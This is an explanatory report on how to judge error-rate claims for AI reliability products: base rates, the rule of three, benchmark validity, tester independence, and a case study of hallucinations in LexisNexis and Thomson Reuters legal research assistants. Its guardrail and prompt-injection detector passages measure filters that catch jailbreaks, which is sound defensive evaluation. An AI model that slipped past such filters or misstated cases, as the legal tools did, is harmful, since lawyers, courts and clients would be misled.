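# Safety claims for AI reliability products and the independent evidence needed to trust them

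## What a reliability layer is and how its error rates are measured

A reliability layer is a product or component added to an AI system, or to human work, to catch, block or correct errors. Some layers act automatically, like a spam filter that controls which messages reach the inbox. Others, like a spelling checker, mark possible errors and leave the decision to a person. Warning systems, like a smoke alarm, run all the time and interrupt people, who must then act in time.

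Companies sell AI guardrails, checkers and warning systems. A guardrail screens the inputs or outputs of a language model (an AI system that produces text) for harmful or forbidden content. Checkers look for hallucinations, which are AI outputs that state something false or credit a source with something it does not say. Warning systems monitor hospital records or bank payments and alert staff when a risk score rises. The maker usually states an error rate, but often nobody outside the company has measured it.

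Filters and checkers cause different harms when they make mistakes. When a filter wrongly blocks a message, the recipient may never learn that it existed. A checker's mistake takes up a reviewer's time and can do more serious harm, such as implicating a named author in misconduct by wrongly flagging a reference in a scientific paper as fabricated. Staff who get too many false warnings start to ignore the real ones.

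### What an accuracy figure leaves out

One company advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98 percent accurate. Accuracy is the share of a product's verdicts that are correct. A buyer can learn almost nothing from the 98 percent figure alone, because it depends on what the tester counted as an error, the mix of cases in the test, the use the test imitated and the product's settings.

The definition of an error can change which product scores higher. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested detectors of fabricated citations on 2,526 reference entries, some genuine and the rest with one of 14 kinds of defect. An invented paper is plainly a hallucination, but conferences have not agreed on whether a real paper listed under the wrong conference counts as one. When Kim and colleagues counted flags on real works with wrong details as false positives, their own rule-based tool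 moved ahead of a two-stage system that had beaten it under the original scoring.

A filter's accuracy depends heavily on the mix of prompts it is tested on. If one prompt in 1,000 is an attack, a filter that never blocks anything is 99.9 percent accurate. Red Hat, a software company that sells tools for running guardrails, notes that a filter that blocks every prompt scores 100 percent on a test containing only dangerous ones. Red Hat also tested two working filters on a roughly even mix of harmless prompts and attacks, including jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to make a model give help it should refuse. A list of text patterns was 51 percent accurate and a small trained classifier 89 percent. Nearly all of the gap came from missed attacks. The pattern list caught 17 percent of attacks and the classifier 82 percent, while both let through about 97 percent of the harmless prompts.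 On traffic where one prompt in 1,000 is an attack, the same filters would be 96.6 and 97.7 percent accurate, and a buyer who compared only those figures would not see that the pattern list misses five attacks in six.

Performance also depends on the use. Deepfakes are AI-made imitations of a real person's face or voice, and many deepfake detectors look for faint traces left by the generating software. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (Ho, Khushu and Raza, 2026) explains that compression in video-call software can erase those traces. A detector's score on clean clips is then a poor guide to how well it will work on a call.

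Settings are the least visible of the four. Most detectors produce a score and raise an alarm when it passes a threshold that somebody chose. A lower threshold catches more errors but also flags more harmless items. For tools that run on a language model, the wording of the instructions is a setting too. In a small experiment with four models, Kim and colleagues found that rewording alone shifted the false-alarm rate on genuine references by 10 to 37 percentage points, although the ranking of the models hardly changed. Even an identical question can get different answers on different runs. *The Instability of Safety* (2025), which analyzes how consistently models refuse harmful requests, compared a single answer per prompt from Llama 3.1 8B with the majority of 20. The single answer gave the wrong verdict on about 7.5 percent of prompts.

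### Four measures and the base-rate problem

Four numbers describe a layer's errors better than accuracy does. The detection rate is the share of real errors or attacks that the layer catches. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it wrongly flags. Both depend on the threshold and the kind of material tested, and a seller can improve one by worsening the other, so a buyer needs both from the same run. The base rate is how common the error or attack is in the setting where the layer is used. Precision, the share of the layer's alarms that are right, can be calculated from the other three.

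In an invented example, a checker checks 100,000 items, of which one in 1,000 is bad. It catches 99 percent of the bad items and wrongly flags 1 percent of the good ones.

| | Bad items | Harmless items | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 99 | 999 | 1,098 |
| Passed | 1 | 98,901 | 98,902 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Of 1,098 alarms, 99 are right. That is 9 percent, from a product that its maker could truthfully call 99 percent accurate. The checker does badly here because harmless items outnumber bad ones so heavily that 1 percent of them swamps 99 percent of the rest. Writing $b$ for the base rate, $D$ for the detection rate and $F$ for the false-positive rate, the general formula is

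$$\text{precision} = \frac{bD}{bD + (1-b)F}.$$

An equivalent formula is easier to work out mentally. The ratio of correct alarms to false ones equals the ratio of bad items to harmless items, multiplied by $D/F$. In the example, that is 1 to 999, times 99, or roughly 1 to 10.

This form also shows that the false-positive rate is the more important number to negotiate. Lowering the detection rate from 99 to 90 percent reduces precision only from 9.0 to 8.3 percent, an example that Ho and colleagues use. Lowering the false-positive rate from 1 percent to 0.1 percent, with detection still at 99 percent, makes about half of all alarms correct.

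Real detectors behave as the formula predicts. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) tests tools that look for prompt injection, which is text hidden in content an AI reads that tries to make the AI follow someone else's instructions. It reported 89 percent precision for one well-trained detector when there were nine harmless items for every attack. At the same threshold, the detector's precision fell to 7 percent with 999 harmless items for every attack, a ratio closer to real traffic. The base rate can also reverse a buyer's choice between products. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) compared ways of spotting AI-generated images and calculated precision for a stream in which 1 percent of images are synthetic. A combination of several detectors had 13 percent precision and a single detector had 57 percent, because the combination had more than nine times the false-positive rate.

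Precision, however, does not measure how many errors a tool misses. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most precise of the independent tools that Kim and colleagues ranked, missed more than half of the hallucinated citations. They estimated that about 2 percent of citations in conference submissions are hallucinated. At that rate, about 16 percent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's flags would be correct, compared with fewer than one in 35 for the least precise tool.

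A layer with low precision can still be useful. In the invented example, a reviewer reads 1,098 items instead of 100,000 and still finds 99 of the 100 bad ones, and an item that passes has only about one chance in 99,000 of being bad. That may work well for a hospital or a bank. The same error rates would be terrible in a product that blocks customers automatically, because it would wrongly turn away about ten customers for each attacker it stopped. Judging either use requires an estimate of the base rate, which the buyer usually has to supply.

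### What a test with no errors proves

Sometimes a vendor reports no errors. Even if a product handles $n$ independent items without an error, its true error rate could be above zero. The question is how high that rate could be before an error-free run became implausible.

If the true rate is $p$, the chance of getting one item right is $1-p$, and the chance of getting all $n$ right is $(1-p)^n$. By convention statisticians set the limit where that chance drops to 5 percent:

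$$(1-p)^n = 0.05.$$

Taking natural logarithms gives $n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3.0$. For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is very close to $-p$. So $np \approx 3$, and

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The rule of three puts the 95 percent upper bound on the error rate near $3/n$ when $n$ independent trials produce no errors. The exact bound, which *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives for small medical trials, is $1 - 0.05^{1/n}$. At 20 trials, the exact bound is 13.9 percent and the rule of three gives 15 percent. The difference is negligible beyond a few dozen trials. Drug regulators have long used the rule to bound the rate of side effects that no patient in a trial has had, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces its first discussion in the medical literature to 1975.

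Bandana Kaur, a researcher at the security company APIsec, applied the rule to a widely used public set of 520 harmful prompts in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026). A system with no failures on the 520 prompts could still have a harm rate of up to one in 174. A system that fails once in 1,000 prompts would pass the test without a single failure 59 percent of the time. Keeping the chance of such a false pass below 5 percent takes 2,995 prompts for that system and just under 300,000 for one that fails once in 100,000. APIsec has a commercial interest in testing, but anyone can check the arithmetic.

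This bound assumes that the prompts are independent. Test writers often create families of prompts by rewording one template, and a system that handles one prompt in a family will probably handle the others. The usual correction divides the number of prompts, $n$, by $1 + (m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the size of a family and $\rho$ is the correlation within it. With families of 25 and a modest correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 520 prompts carry about as much information as 153 unrelated ones. The bound then rises roughly from 0.6 percent to 2 percent.

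*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of any "no events" claim to ask how thoroughly the investigators looked, as well as how many patients they followed and for how long. If the people checking an AI's output notice only half of its errors, finding no errors in the test puts an upper bound of about $6/n$ on the true error rate. Kaur points out that the bound covers only the kind of material in the test. A product could fail on every item of a type the test omitted, and no number of clean results on other types would reveal it.

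### Kinds of evidence, from weakest to strongest

The main kinds of evidence, from weakest to strongest, are a demonstration, the vendor's own benchmark, an outside benchmark, red-teaming, external validation and monitoring in use. Evidence ranks higher when the seller has less control over the test and when the test more closely resembles the buyer's situation. The order is rough, because a careless validation study at another site can be weaker evidence than a careful outside benchmark.

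A demonstration proves that the product can work on an item the seller picked. There is no denominator, so no error rate follows.

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with known answers, used to score systems. A vendor's own benchmark yields a rate, but the vendor chose the items, the definition of an error and the threshold, so the result is best read as an upper bound on the product's performance. Kim and colleagues treated their own citation checker this way. They had developed it alongside the list of defects in their test, so they left it out of the ranking and presented its score as an upper bound.

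With an outside benchmark, the seller doesn't pick the test items, and buyers can compare rival products on the same ones. But scores can be inflated by train-test contamination, which occurs when a system saw the test items, or very similar ones, in training. This is hard to prevent once the items are public. Outside benchmarks can also be very different from ordinary use. Kaur compared two public sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. The queries came from everyday conversations, so the comparison doesn't show how well the benchmark prompts resemble what real attackers type.

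Red-teaming is testing by people or programs that actively try to make a system fail. One reproducible success proves that the failure is possible, which a clean benchmark result cannot rule out. It does not show how often the failure will happen in ordinary use, where people are not trying to cause it. A failed attack is strong evidence of safety only if the attackers break unsafe systems much more often than safe ones. Kaur offers an invented case in which a team breaks 90 percent of unsafe systems and 10 percent of safe ones. If that team fails, the odds that the system is safe rise ninefold. If a team instead breaks 90 percent of unsafe systems and 85 percent of safe ones, five failed campaigns in a row are weaker evidence than one failure by the first team. A claim such as "our testers succeeded in only 2 percent of attempts" means little until somebody has measured the same testers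 against a system with known weaknesses. Kaur adds that an expert who sends a hundred probes, each shaped by the last reply, has run one trial, not a hundred.

External validation means measuring a product on data from a place or time other than those it was built on. It catches failures that a benchmark from the original setting misses. In experiments by Kim and colleagues, OpenAI's model GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged 41 percent of genuine papers from 2021 to 2023. It wrongly flagged 76 percent of those from 2024 and 2025, many too recent for its training data. External validation in one new setting does not show how the product will perform in another, or how its next version will perform.

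Monitoring in use is the only kind of evidence that reflects the buyer's own cases, base rate and settings, and the only kind that can reveal changes over time. Kim and colleagues ran Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 on the same entries in May and September 2026. Its false-positive rate rose from 7 to 15 percent, so a customer relying on the May figure would have had about twice as many false alarms as expected by September. The team had changed nothing that would explain the rise, and they attribute such shifts to drift in the hosted services they used to access the models.

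Staff who monitor a reliability layer see the items it flags, but they miss the errors it passes unless someone also checks a random sample of the passed items. A correct alarm also doesn't always prevent harm. Ho and colleagues give the example of a fraudulent video call, where a detector may correctly identify the fake face after the employee has already sent the money. They propose counting both the attacks stopped before the victim complies and the legitimate calls that go through undisturbed. Monitoring also starts only after the buyer has exposed people to the product, so the weaker kinds of evidence still matter.

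### Whether benchmarks measure the right thing

Most published evidence about AI products consists of benchmark scores, but even a fair, public and large benchmark can measure something other than what its title describes. Researchers use the term "construct validity" for how well a score supports claims about what it is supposed to represent.

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) conducted the largest study of this question, *Measuring what Matters*. They searched 46,114 articles from the proceedings of six leading machine learning and language processing conferences and narrowed them down using keywords and a language model. From the remaining articles, 29 expert reviewers selected 445 that introduced a benchmark for language models. About 78 percent of these defined what they set out to measure, though nearly half of the definitions were contested. Fewer than 10 percent used complete real-world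 tasks. About 27 percent relied at least partly on convenience sampling, which means taking whatever data was easy to get. Only 16 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so in the rest a reader cannot tell whether a gap between two systems is more than luck. In 53 percent, there was some evidence that the benchmark was valid.

These figures describe what benchmark makers wrote down, and a test can be sound even if nobody argued that it was. The review also left out benchmarks that companies publish without peer review, which are the source of many product claims. Agreement between reviewers was moderate on the 46 articles that two people coded.

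In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, dropped eight benchmarks with scoring problems, and checked whether tests of the same thing ranked the models in the same order. Tests of abilities such as reasoning mostly did, but safety tests often did not. Correlations among benchmarks of refusal, unsafe content detection and social bias were frequently near zero or negative. A buyer could therefore choose a product as "safe" based on one of these tests and reject it based on another.

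Scores on one bias test tracked reasoning skill more closely than they tracked scores on other bias tests. Its items describe an ambiguous situation, such as a man and a woman who both go to the gym, and ask which of the two is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell, and a model may miss it because of prejudice or poor reasoning. Companies often report only this bias test when they release new models. Desai and colleagues avoid calling the safety benchmarks badly made, since "safety" may cover several separate things. Either way, a buyer needs someone to read the test items, because a benchmark's name is not enough to show what it measures.

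### Who controls the test

Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* reports a keynote in which Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the AI testing organization Humane Intelligence, said that companies usually "write their own tests and they grade themselves." An independent evaluation is a test whose data, method and publication are outside the control of the company whose product is being tested. In practice, a test can be independent in some of these respects but not others.

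A tester who depends on the seller for fees, or who sells a rival product, has a reason to bias the results. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) treats financial conflicts as manageable through disclosure and recusal, and political and ideological ones as harder to spot. *IBIB* (2026), a comparison of eleven AI systems by employees of Iterate.ai, is a good example of disclosure. It states that Iterate.ai competes with some of the ranked firms, that the company paid the full $245.99 cost of running the tests without vendor credits or discounts, and that the vendors had no chance to reply before publication.

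If the tester publishes the test items, developers can train on them, but if the tester keeps them private, as Iterate.ai did, readers can't check the result, which *IBIB* also concedes. Having a body with no stake in the result hold the items would solve both problems.

What a tester can find depends on their access. Someone who can only send queries to a product sees less than someone with its logs and internal workings. The seller can also restrict access partway through a review, so *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends that the parties agree on access rights before it begins. It also warns that developer control over an evaluator's notes or records undermines the result. Free use of a company's service is a weak form of access, because the company can end it. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) studied twelve African evaluation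 projects and found that teams who designed their own tests but did not control the computers, funding and model access behind them were at most partially independent. They describe a 2025 international exercise in which Kenya's AI Safety Institute wrote test tasks on fraud and phishing and prepared data in Kiswahili. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing, and the published record documents no model runs by Kenya.

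Adan and colleagues count an evaluation as independent only if the evaluators can use their own judgment and communicate their findings without undue influence from the developer or whoever supplies the equipment. They also require that evaluators can repeat the tests and continue them over time, which matters for products that change every few months. Even so, the right to publish may be of little use if the seller withholds the information evaluators need to reach a verdict. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* proposes that regulators accept "insufficient evidence" as a valid finding, so that a company cannot pass by withholding its records.

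## Legal research tools sold as free of hallucinations

Lawyers support their arguments by citing earlier court decisions, which judges and opposing lawyers can look up. In 2023 a New York lawyer faced sanctions for filing a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up, and many similar incidents followed. Between October 2023 and January 2024, the two companies that have long dominated American legal research, LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters (the owner of Westlaw), introduced AI assistants meant to avoid this problem. A team from Stanford and Yale ran the first systematic test of these assistants in the spring of 2024 and reported the results in *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025).

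### How retrieval-augmented generation works

The reliability layer in these products is retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, which looks up documents and hands them to a language model before the model answers. A model without it works like a student in a closed-book exam. Asked when the Supreme Court decided *Brown v. Board of Education*, it will probably get the year right, because the case is famous. For an obscure case it may produce a year that merely looks plausible. RAG turns this into an open-book exam, in four steps:

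1. A search program compares the lawyer's question with a database of cases, statutes and commentary. It may match words, or it may match embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text.
2. The program ranks what it finds and keeps a handful of passages.
3. It passes those passages to the language model together with the question.
4. The model writes an answer based on them, with links to the documents.

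Sellers build checks into their tools. In *How Lexis+ AI Delivers Trustworthy Linked Legal Citations* (2024), Serena Wellen, a vice president at LexisNexis, lists five for the company's assistant, Lexis+ AI. It searches by words and by meaning, favors recent material, ranks results using the company's records of how later courts treated a case, favors important cases and courts, and confirms that the cases it cites are real. None of the five compares the finished sentence with the case cited for it.

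Each step can go wrong, and one error can lead to the next. Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who does not exist. It returned *Luther v. Locke*, a real order from a federal court in Virginia. The plaintiff's name was Luther and the short order uses the word "judge" nine times, so the search probably found it as the closest match to a question that no document could answer. The model then presented the order, which Judge Brinkema wrote, as Wilgarten's, and added a sentence implying that a Judge Ellis had written it.

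The search step is harder in law than in most fields because a passage can match the question almost word for word and still be useless. It may come from another state, interpret another statute or state a rule that a higher court has since overruled. The writing step is also difficult because a court's opinion recounts what each side argued, what the lower court did and what other cases held before it reaches its own decision, or holding. A model that lifts a sentence from the wrong part may attribute to the court a view it rejected.

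### What "hallucination-free" promised

In *How Lexis+ AI Delivers Hallucination-Free Linked Legal Citations*, the original version of the same post, Wellen wrote that "Lexis+ AI delivers 100% hallucination-free linked legal citations." This promises only that a linked citation leads to a real document. An answer could still misstate the law, and Wellen told users to check any citation that lacked a link. She also wrote that no generative AI tool could be 100 percent accurate. Magesh and colleagues observe that a tool could keep the promise by linking to *Brown v. Board of Education* in reply to every question. They also mention a report of Lexis+ AI citing cases from 2025 in 2024, so even this narrow promise may not have held.

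Other claims were broader. Casetext, which Thomson Reuters bought in 2023, said its assistant CoCounsel "does not make up facts." A Thomson Reuters executive said of hallucinations, "We avoid [them]," crediting Westlaw's trusted content and the company's own checks. Mike Dahn, head of product management for Westlaw, said in an interview that RAG "dramatically reduces hallucinations to nearly zero," then talked about made-up case names and statutes. Another Thomson Reuters executive had defined hallucinations as plausible answers that are completely false. A lawyer reading these statements together could not tell which errors the company meant.

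LLRX's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* compares archived web pages with current ones and shows that LexisNexis has since replaced "Hallucination-Free" with "Trustworthy" in the title of Wellen's post. LexisNexis also removed the opening paragraph that repeated the claim, though the page's address still contains the old wording. At least one litigant had already relied on the claim. A filing in an American case quoted the removed paragraph to explain its false citations, and the attorney was fined $3,500.

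### The Stanford and Yale test

Magesh and colleagues wrote or collected 202 questions. Eighty were general research questions, including some from bar exam preparation. Seventy concerned law that varies by place or time, such as points on which federal appeals courts disagree. Thirty asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 rested on a mistaken premise. They preregistered the questions with an outside registry before running the test, so they could not choose questions based on which ones the tools got wrong.

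They then pasted each question by hand into Lexis+ AI and two Thomson Reuters products. Ask Practical Law AI searches only a library of practical guides, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research searches cases, statutes and regulations. For comparison, they put the questions to GPT-4, a general model from OpenAI, which had no database to search.

The study defines hallucination to include false statements and citations that do not support the answer, as well as invented cases. For example, if the question is whether the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage, "yes" with a citation to *Obergefell v. Hodges*, which recognized the right, is accurate. "Yes" with a citation to *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning, is a hallucination even though the answer is right. "Yes" with no citation is incomplete, and so is a refusal to answer. A correct answer that omits part of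 what the user asked for still counts as correct.

People with legal training graded every answer because the team judged that software could not reliably tell a court's holding from its passing remarks. Three labelers shared the work. A fourth, who had only the written instructions, then graded a random sample of 48 answers and agreed with the original label on 41 of them (85.4 percent). At that rate, two careful readers would classify about one answer in seven differently. Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement expected by chance, was 0.77 on a scale where 1 is perfect, a level researchers usually call substantial agreement.

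| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, leaving out incomplete answers | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% | 219 |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% | 350 |
| Ask Practical Law AI | about 20% | 62% | 17% | about 46% | 175 |

The fifth column, calculated from the published percentages, matters because a tool that often declines to answer has fewer chances to be wrong. Ask Practical Law AI ties with Lexis+ AI in the fourth column only because it gave no usable answer to most questions. All three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4. When the two Thomson Reuters products answered directly, however, their answers were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's.

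Westlaw's tool wrote the longest answers, and Magesh and colleagues suggest that longer answers have more places for an error. If errors fell evenly across the text at the rate Lexis+ AI made them, a 350-word answer would contain at least one about 31 percent of the time. The observed figure for Westlaw's tool was 44 percent, so by this rough calculation, length explains less than half of the gap between the two tools.

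The causes of the hallucinations also differed between the products. The team could often tell which step had failed because the tools display the documents they retrieve. Poor searching contributed to 47 percent of the hallucinations from Lexis+ AI and 20 percent of those from Westlaw's tool. Reasoning errors, in which the model often had the right document but misread it, contributed to 28 percent of Lexis's and 61 percent of Westlaw's. A better search engine would therefore have helped Lexis+ AI much more than Westlaw's tool. Neither tool was easily misled by a false premise in the question, a known weakness of general chatbots.

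### A real case cited for the opposite of its holding

In *Robers v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court considered how much a person convicted of loan fraud must repay. The law reduces the sum if the victim has already got back "any part" of the lost property. The question was whether a bank that lent money against a house gets back part of what it lost when it takes the house. This matters to the defendant because the house may lose value before the bank can sell it.

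Westlaw's tool cited *Robers* for the rule that a lender who receives the collateral has received part of the loan money back. The Supreme Court held the reverse in that case, deciding that the restitution statute's reference to returned property means the property the banks lost and "not to the collateral."

A lawyer who checked this answer quickly would see that the link opens, the case exists, the citation is correct, the court is the highest in the country, and the case is about exactly the right subject. A citator, which is a service that marks cases later courts have rejected, would not flag the case, because the case is sound and the error is in the answer. The lawyer would find the error only by reading the passage. Magesh and colleagues call errors like this "potentially more dangerous than fabricating a case outright," because they are harder to spot. Of the ten Westlaw errors they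 describe in detail, four reverse what a court held.

The protective features may have made some answers harder to check. Several times, Westlaw's tool stated a rule from an overruled case without citing any case. The researchers suspect that the software added citations after the model wrote the text and left out any that Westlaw's citator had flagged. If so, the software hid the warning but left the false statement in place. The researchers could not confirm this from outside the product.

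### The companies' replies and the retest

The May 2024 version of the study included Ask Practical Law AI but omitted Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, the Thomson Reuters product built for the kind of question in the test. LawSites' *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding that AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) describes the dispute. Thomson Reuters said that the researchers had used a tool for something it was not meant to do. The study had also quoted Dahn's "nearly zero" remark against the company, although Dahn was talking about the untested product. Daniel Ho, one of the researchers, replied that the team had asked three times for access to AI-Assisted Research without getting it.

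Thomson Reuters then provided access, and the researchers ran the same questions on AI-Assisted Research between May 23 and 27. The complaint about the wrong product had been fair, but AI-Assisted Research had the 33 percent hallucination rate shown in the table, nearly double that of either tool in the first version.

Thomson Reuters responded that its internal tests had shown accuracy of "approximately 90%," according to Artificial Lawyer's *Thomson Reuters Contradicts Stanford GenAI Study* (2024). The tests used hundreds of real research questions. Two lawyers graded each answer, and a more senior lawyer settled disagreements. Several differences could explain the gap between this figure and the study's 42 percent. Thomson Reuters said that its figure reflected how customers actually use the product, while Magesh and colleagues chose difficult questions on purpose. The 42 percent also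 excludes incomplete answers, a quarter of the total, some of which were correct but lacked citations. Because the company's test was internal, outsiders cannot work out how much of the gap each difference explains.

LexisNexis said that its own analysis showed a much lower hallucination rate, that the researchers had used a broad definition of the term, and that they had never contacted the company. It had also released a new version in late April 2024, just after the researchers finished testing the old one.

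Magesh and colleagues concede that their percentages do not estimate how often a working lawyer would meet an error, because only the vendors know what lawyers ask. Difficult questions are fair for the team's purpose, which was to check whether RAG had solved the problem, as the advertising suggested. But a law firm planning how many hours to set aside for checking would need the error rate in ordinary use. The definition of hallucination is harder to dismiss as a matter of taste, since a lawyer who files a brief citing *Robers* for the wrong rule is not helped by the fact that *Robers* exists. Dahn himself later argued in *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?* (2024) for speaking of "errors" or "inaccuracies," because people often use "hallucination" to mean only fabrication.

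The scores are out of date. The journal article appeared in April 2025, about a year after the tests. By then LexisNexis had introduced another assistant, Protégé, and Thomson Reuters followed with CoCounsel Legal in August 2025. LLRX, which otherwise praises the study, calls it foolish to cite the figures against vendors in 2026, because the tools have become much better. The 17 and 33 percent figures remain good evidence about what the companies were selling when they made their claims, but not about products on sale today.

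### The Vals legal research report

Vals AI, an American company that tests AI systems, published a newer comparison in October 2025. *VLAIR* covers the specialist legal tools Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage, as well as ChatGPT. Large law firms supplied 200 research questions with model answers, and Vals AI later dropped one question because of an error in its wording. Lawyers from one American firm answered the same questions without generative AI. Lawyers and law librarians then graded all the answers without knowing who or what had written them.

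The overall score weighted accuracy at 50 percent, the quality of the cited sources at 40 percent and presentation at 10 percent. The AI products scored between 74 and 78 percent, and the lawyers scored 69 percent. On accuracy alone, the four products were close to 80 percent, compared with 71 percent for the lawyers. ChatGPT matched the specialist tools on accuracy but scored six points lower on sources.

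These percentages are average scores, so they are not comparable with the Stanford and Yale figures. Graders gave each answer from zero to three points for accuracy, and an answer that reached the right conclusion with a minor factual error or misreading of the law could still earn two. An average of 80 percent could come from a set in which 40 percent of answers earned full marks and 60 percent earned two points. Magesh and colleagues would have counted any answer with a factual error, however small, as hallucinated. The rise from 65 percent for the best tool in 2024 to about 80 percent in 2025 therefore does not measure progress, and the Vals scores do not give a hallucination rate.

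The comparison with lawyers also needs care, because graders marked answers against a checklist from the law firms and short answers lost points for omissions. When asked whether the Federal Trade Commission has power over nonprofit organizations, the lawyers scored 18 percent with a brief reply, while the AI products scored between 80 and 100 percent with long ones. But the lawyers had fewer scores of zero. They got full marks on a question about sales through an "unlicensed broker," which they understood to concern securities. Some AI answers treated it as a real estate question, and the products scored between 3 and 80 percent. For a buyer of a reliability product, a rare confident answer to the wrong question may matter more than the average score.

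Vals AI also told the products where to look, with instructions such as "Search federal case law to answer this question." That removed part of the search problem that caused many of LexisNexis's errors in 2024. The products still scored 14 points lower on questions that involved more than one jurisdiction than on the rest.

### What voluntary entry and withdrawal do to a ranking

None of the three largest legal research platforms appears in the October report. LawSites reports that Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis did not enter and gave no reason. vLex, which makes the assistant Vincent AI, agreed to take part but withdrew before publication, saying the benchmark was not designed for enterprise tools.

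LexisNexis's product was part of Vals AI's first report, in February 2025, but Law360's *Harvey Leads In Benchmarking Study Against Human Lawyers* records that it withdrew from every task except legal research. Vals AI then moved legal research into the separate study that LexisNexis did not enter. LexisNexis told the trade press that a major upgrade had made the results "out-of-date and inaccurate," according to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Publishes Results of First Legal AI Benchmark Study* (2025). That may well have been true, but these products change every few months, so almost any vendor could give the same reason for withdrawing from almost any test.

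Vals AI tests a product only with the vendor's approval and lets the vendor withdraw at any time before publication. Vendors help connect their products and confirm that the test uses them as intended, which prevents complaints like the one Thomson Reuters made in 2024, that the tester had picked the wrong tool. But each vendor can also block publication of its own result. Vals AI discloses that at least one participant is its customer.

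In an invented example of the veto's effect, ten equally good products would each average 75 if the test were repeated many times. Luck moves the scores in any single run up or down, with a standard deviation of four points. If every vendor that scores below 75 withdraws, about five products remain, with an average of about 78. Readers see a table of products that all score above 75, ranked entirely by luck. The distortion occurs only if vendors learn their scores before they decide whether to withdraw, and it grows with the amount of luck in the test.

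Vendors that choose not to enter bias the ranking in a different way. A small company gains a lot from a good score. Alexi (2025) announced its result under the headline "Independent Benchmark Validates Alexi's Performance" and noted that many well-known companies had stayed out. A market leader whose customers already subscribe to its databases gains little from a good score and could lose a lot from a bad one. It may stay out whether its product is good or bad, so its absence is only weak evidence about quality. If buyers treated every absence as a bad sign, vendors with good products would have a reason to enter, but that pressure is weak where two companies hold most of the market.

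The report's scores still describe the four products that stayed in it, but they don't support conclusions about legal AI in general or about the tools most American lawyers use. Magesh and colleagues avoided the vendors' veto by testing LexisNexis's product without asking permission. LexisNexis's terms forbid automated queries, so their test was smaller and slower. They got access to Westlaw's tool only after publishing a result that Thomson Reuters wanted to correct.

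### Errors in a brief prepared with CoCounsel

In April 2026 the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, described what one of the untested tools had contributed to a real case, *United States v. Farris*. The defendant had pleaded guilty to drug charges and appealed the longer sentence he received for playing a leading role. His court-appointed lawyer, Steven Howe, filed two briefs. The judges became suspicious when they saw that the main brief's file name was "CoCounsel Skill Results."

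Three quotations in the briefs do not exist in the sources cited for them, though all the sources are real. The briefs also misstated two decisions of the same court. They claimed that *United States v. Washington* had reversed a sentence increase like Farris's, when the court had upheld it. In *United States v. Anthony*, the court did overturn an increase, but over a method of counting that had nothing to do with Farris, and the defendant had conceded that he supervised others.

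Howe said that a staff member had uploaded documents to CoCounsel to produce a first draft, which he then worked on for six hours. He accepted that the AI had produced the false quotations and that he had not checked them. The court removed him from the case, refused to pay him for the appeal and referred him for possible discipline. His client's appeal must start again with new briefs.

The mistake about *Washington*, like the one about *Robers* two years earlier, was to cite a real case for the opposite of what it decided. The judges wrote that citing real authorities did not excuse Howe, and they cited Magesh and colleagues for the point that tools from trusted providers also need checking. One brief can't establish how often CoCounsel makes such errors, since nobody knows how many accurate briefs lawyers have drafted with it. But it shows that such errors could still reach a court after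 August 2025, when Howe's office acquired the product. The false quotations were easy to catch, because a program can search a cited case for the exact words.

Lawyers are responsible for catching a tool's errors, and the vendors now stress this. LexisNexis (2025) told users to trust only linked citations and to verify each one before use. *If You Can't Verify It, You Can't Sign It* (2026), by Emily Colbert of Thomson Reuters, makes the same point. Daniel Linna, who directs law and technology initiatives at Northwestern University's law school, says in eDiscovery Today's *Attorneys Are Blaming Legal AI* (2026) that such errors "say a lot more about the lawyer than the platform." That is right as a rule of professional conduct, but buyers still face the problem Magesh and colleagues described. A lawyer who checks every sentence loses much of the time the tool was supposed to save, and one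 who checks less needs to know the error rate.

Most of the available figures still come from the sellers. Thomson Reuters' *How Consumer AI Tools Create Hidden Malpractice Risks for Law Firms* credits CoCounsel Legal with accuracy "exceeding 95%," against 60 to 70 percent for consumer tools. Vals AI found no such gap between ChatGPT and the three specialist products it tested, though CoCounsel was not among them. In 2026 Thomson Reuters rebuilt CoCounsel and began calling it "fiduciary-grade," a term that, according to Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*, includes a promise that every citation leads to a source the lawyer can open. *Robers* would have met that condition. Thomson Reuters also offers Deep Research Verify, which comes closer to the problem by checking whether the cited authority supports the statement made about it. A lawyer who wants to use it instead of reading the cases needs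 to know what share of unsupported citations it misses.

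## Clinical summaries sold with an error rate below one in 100,000

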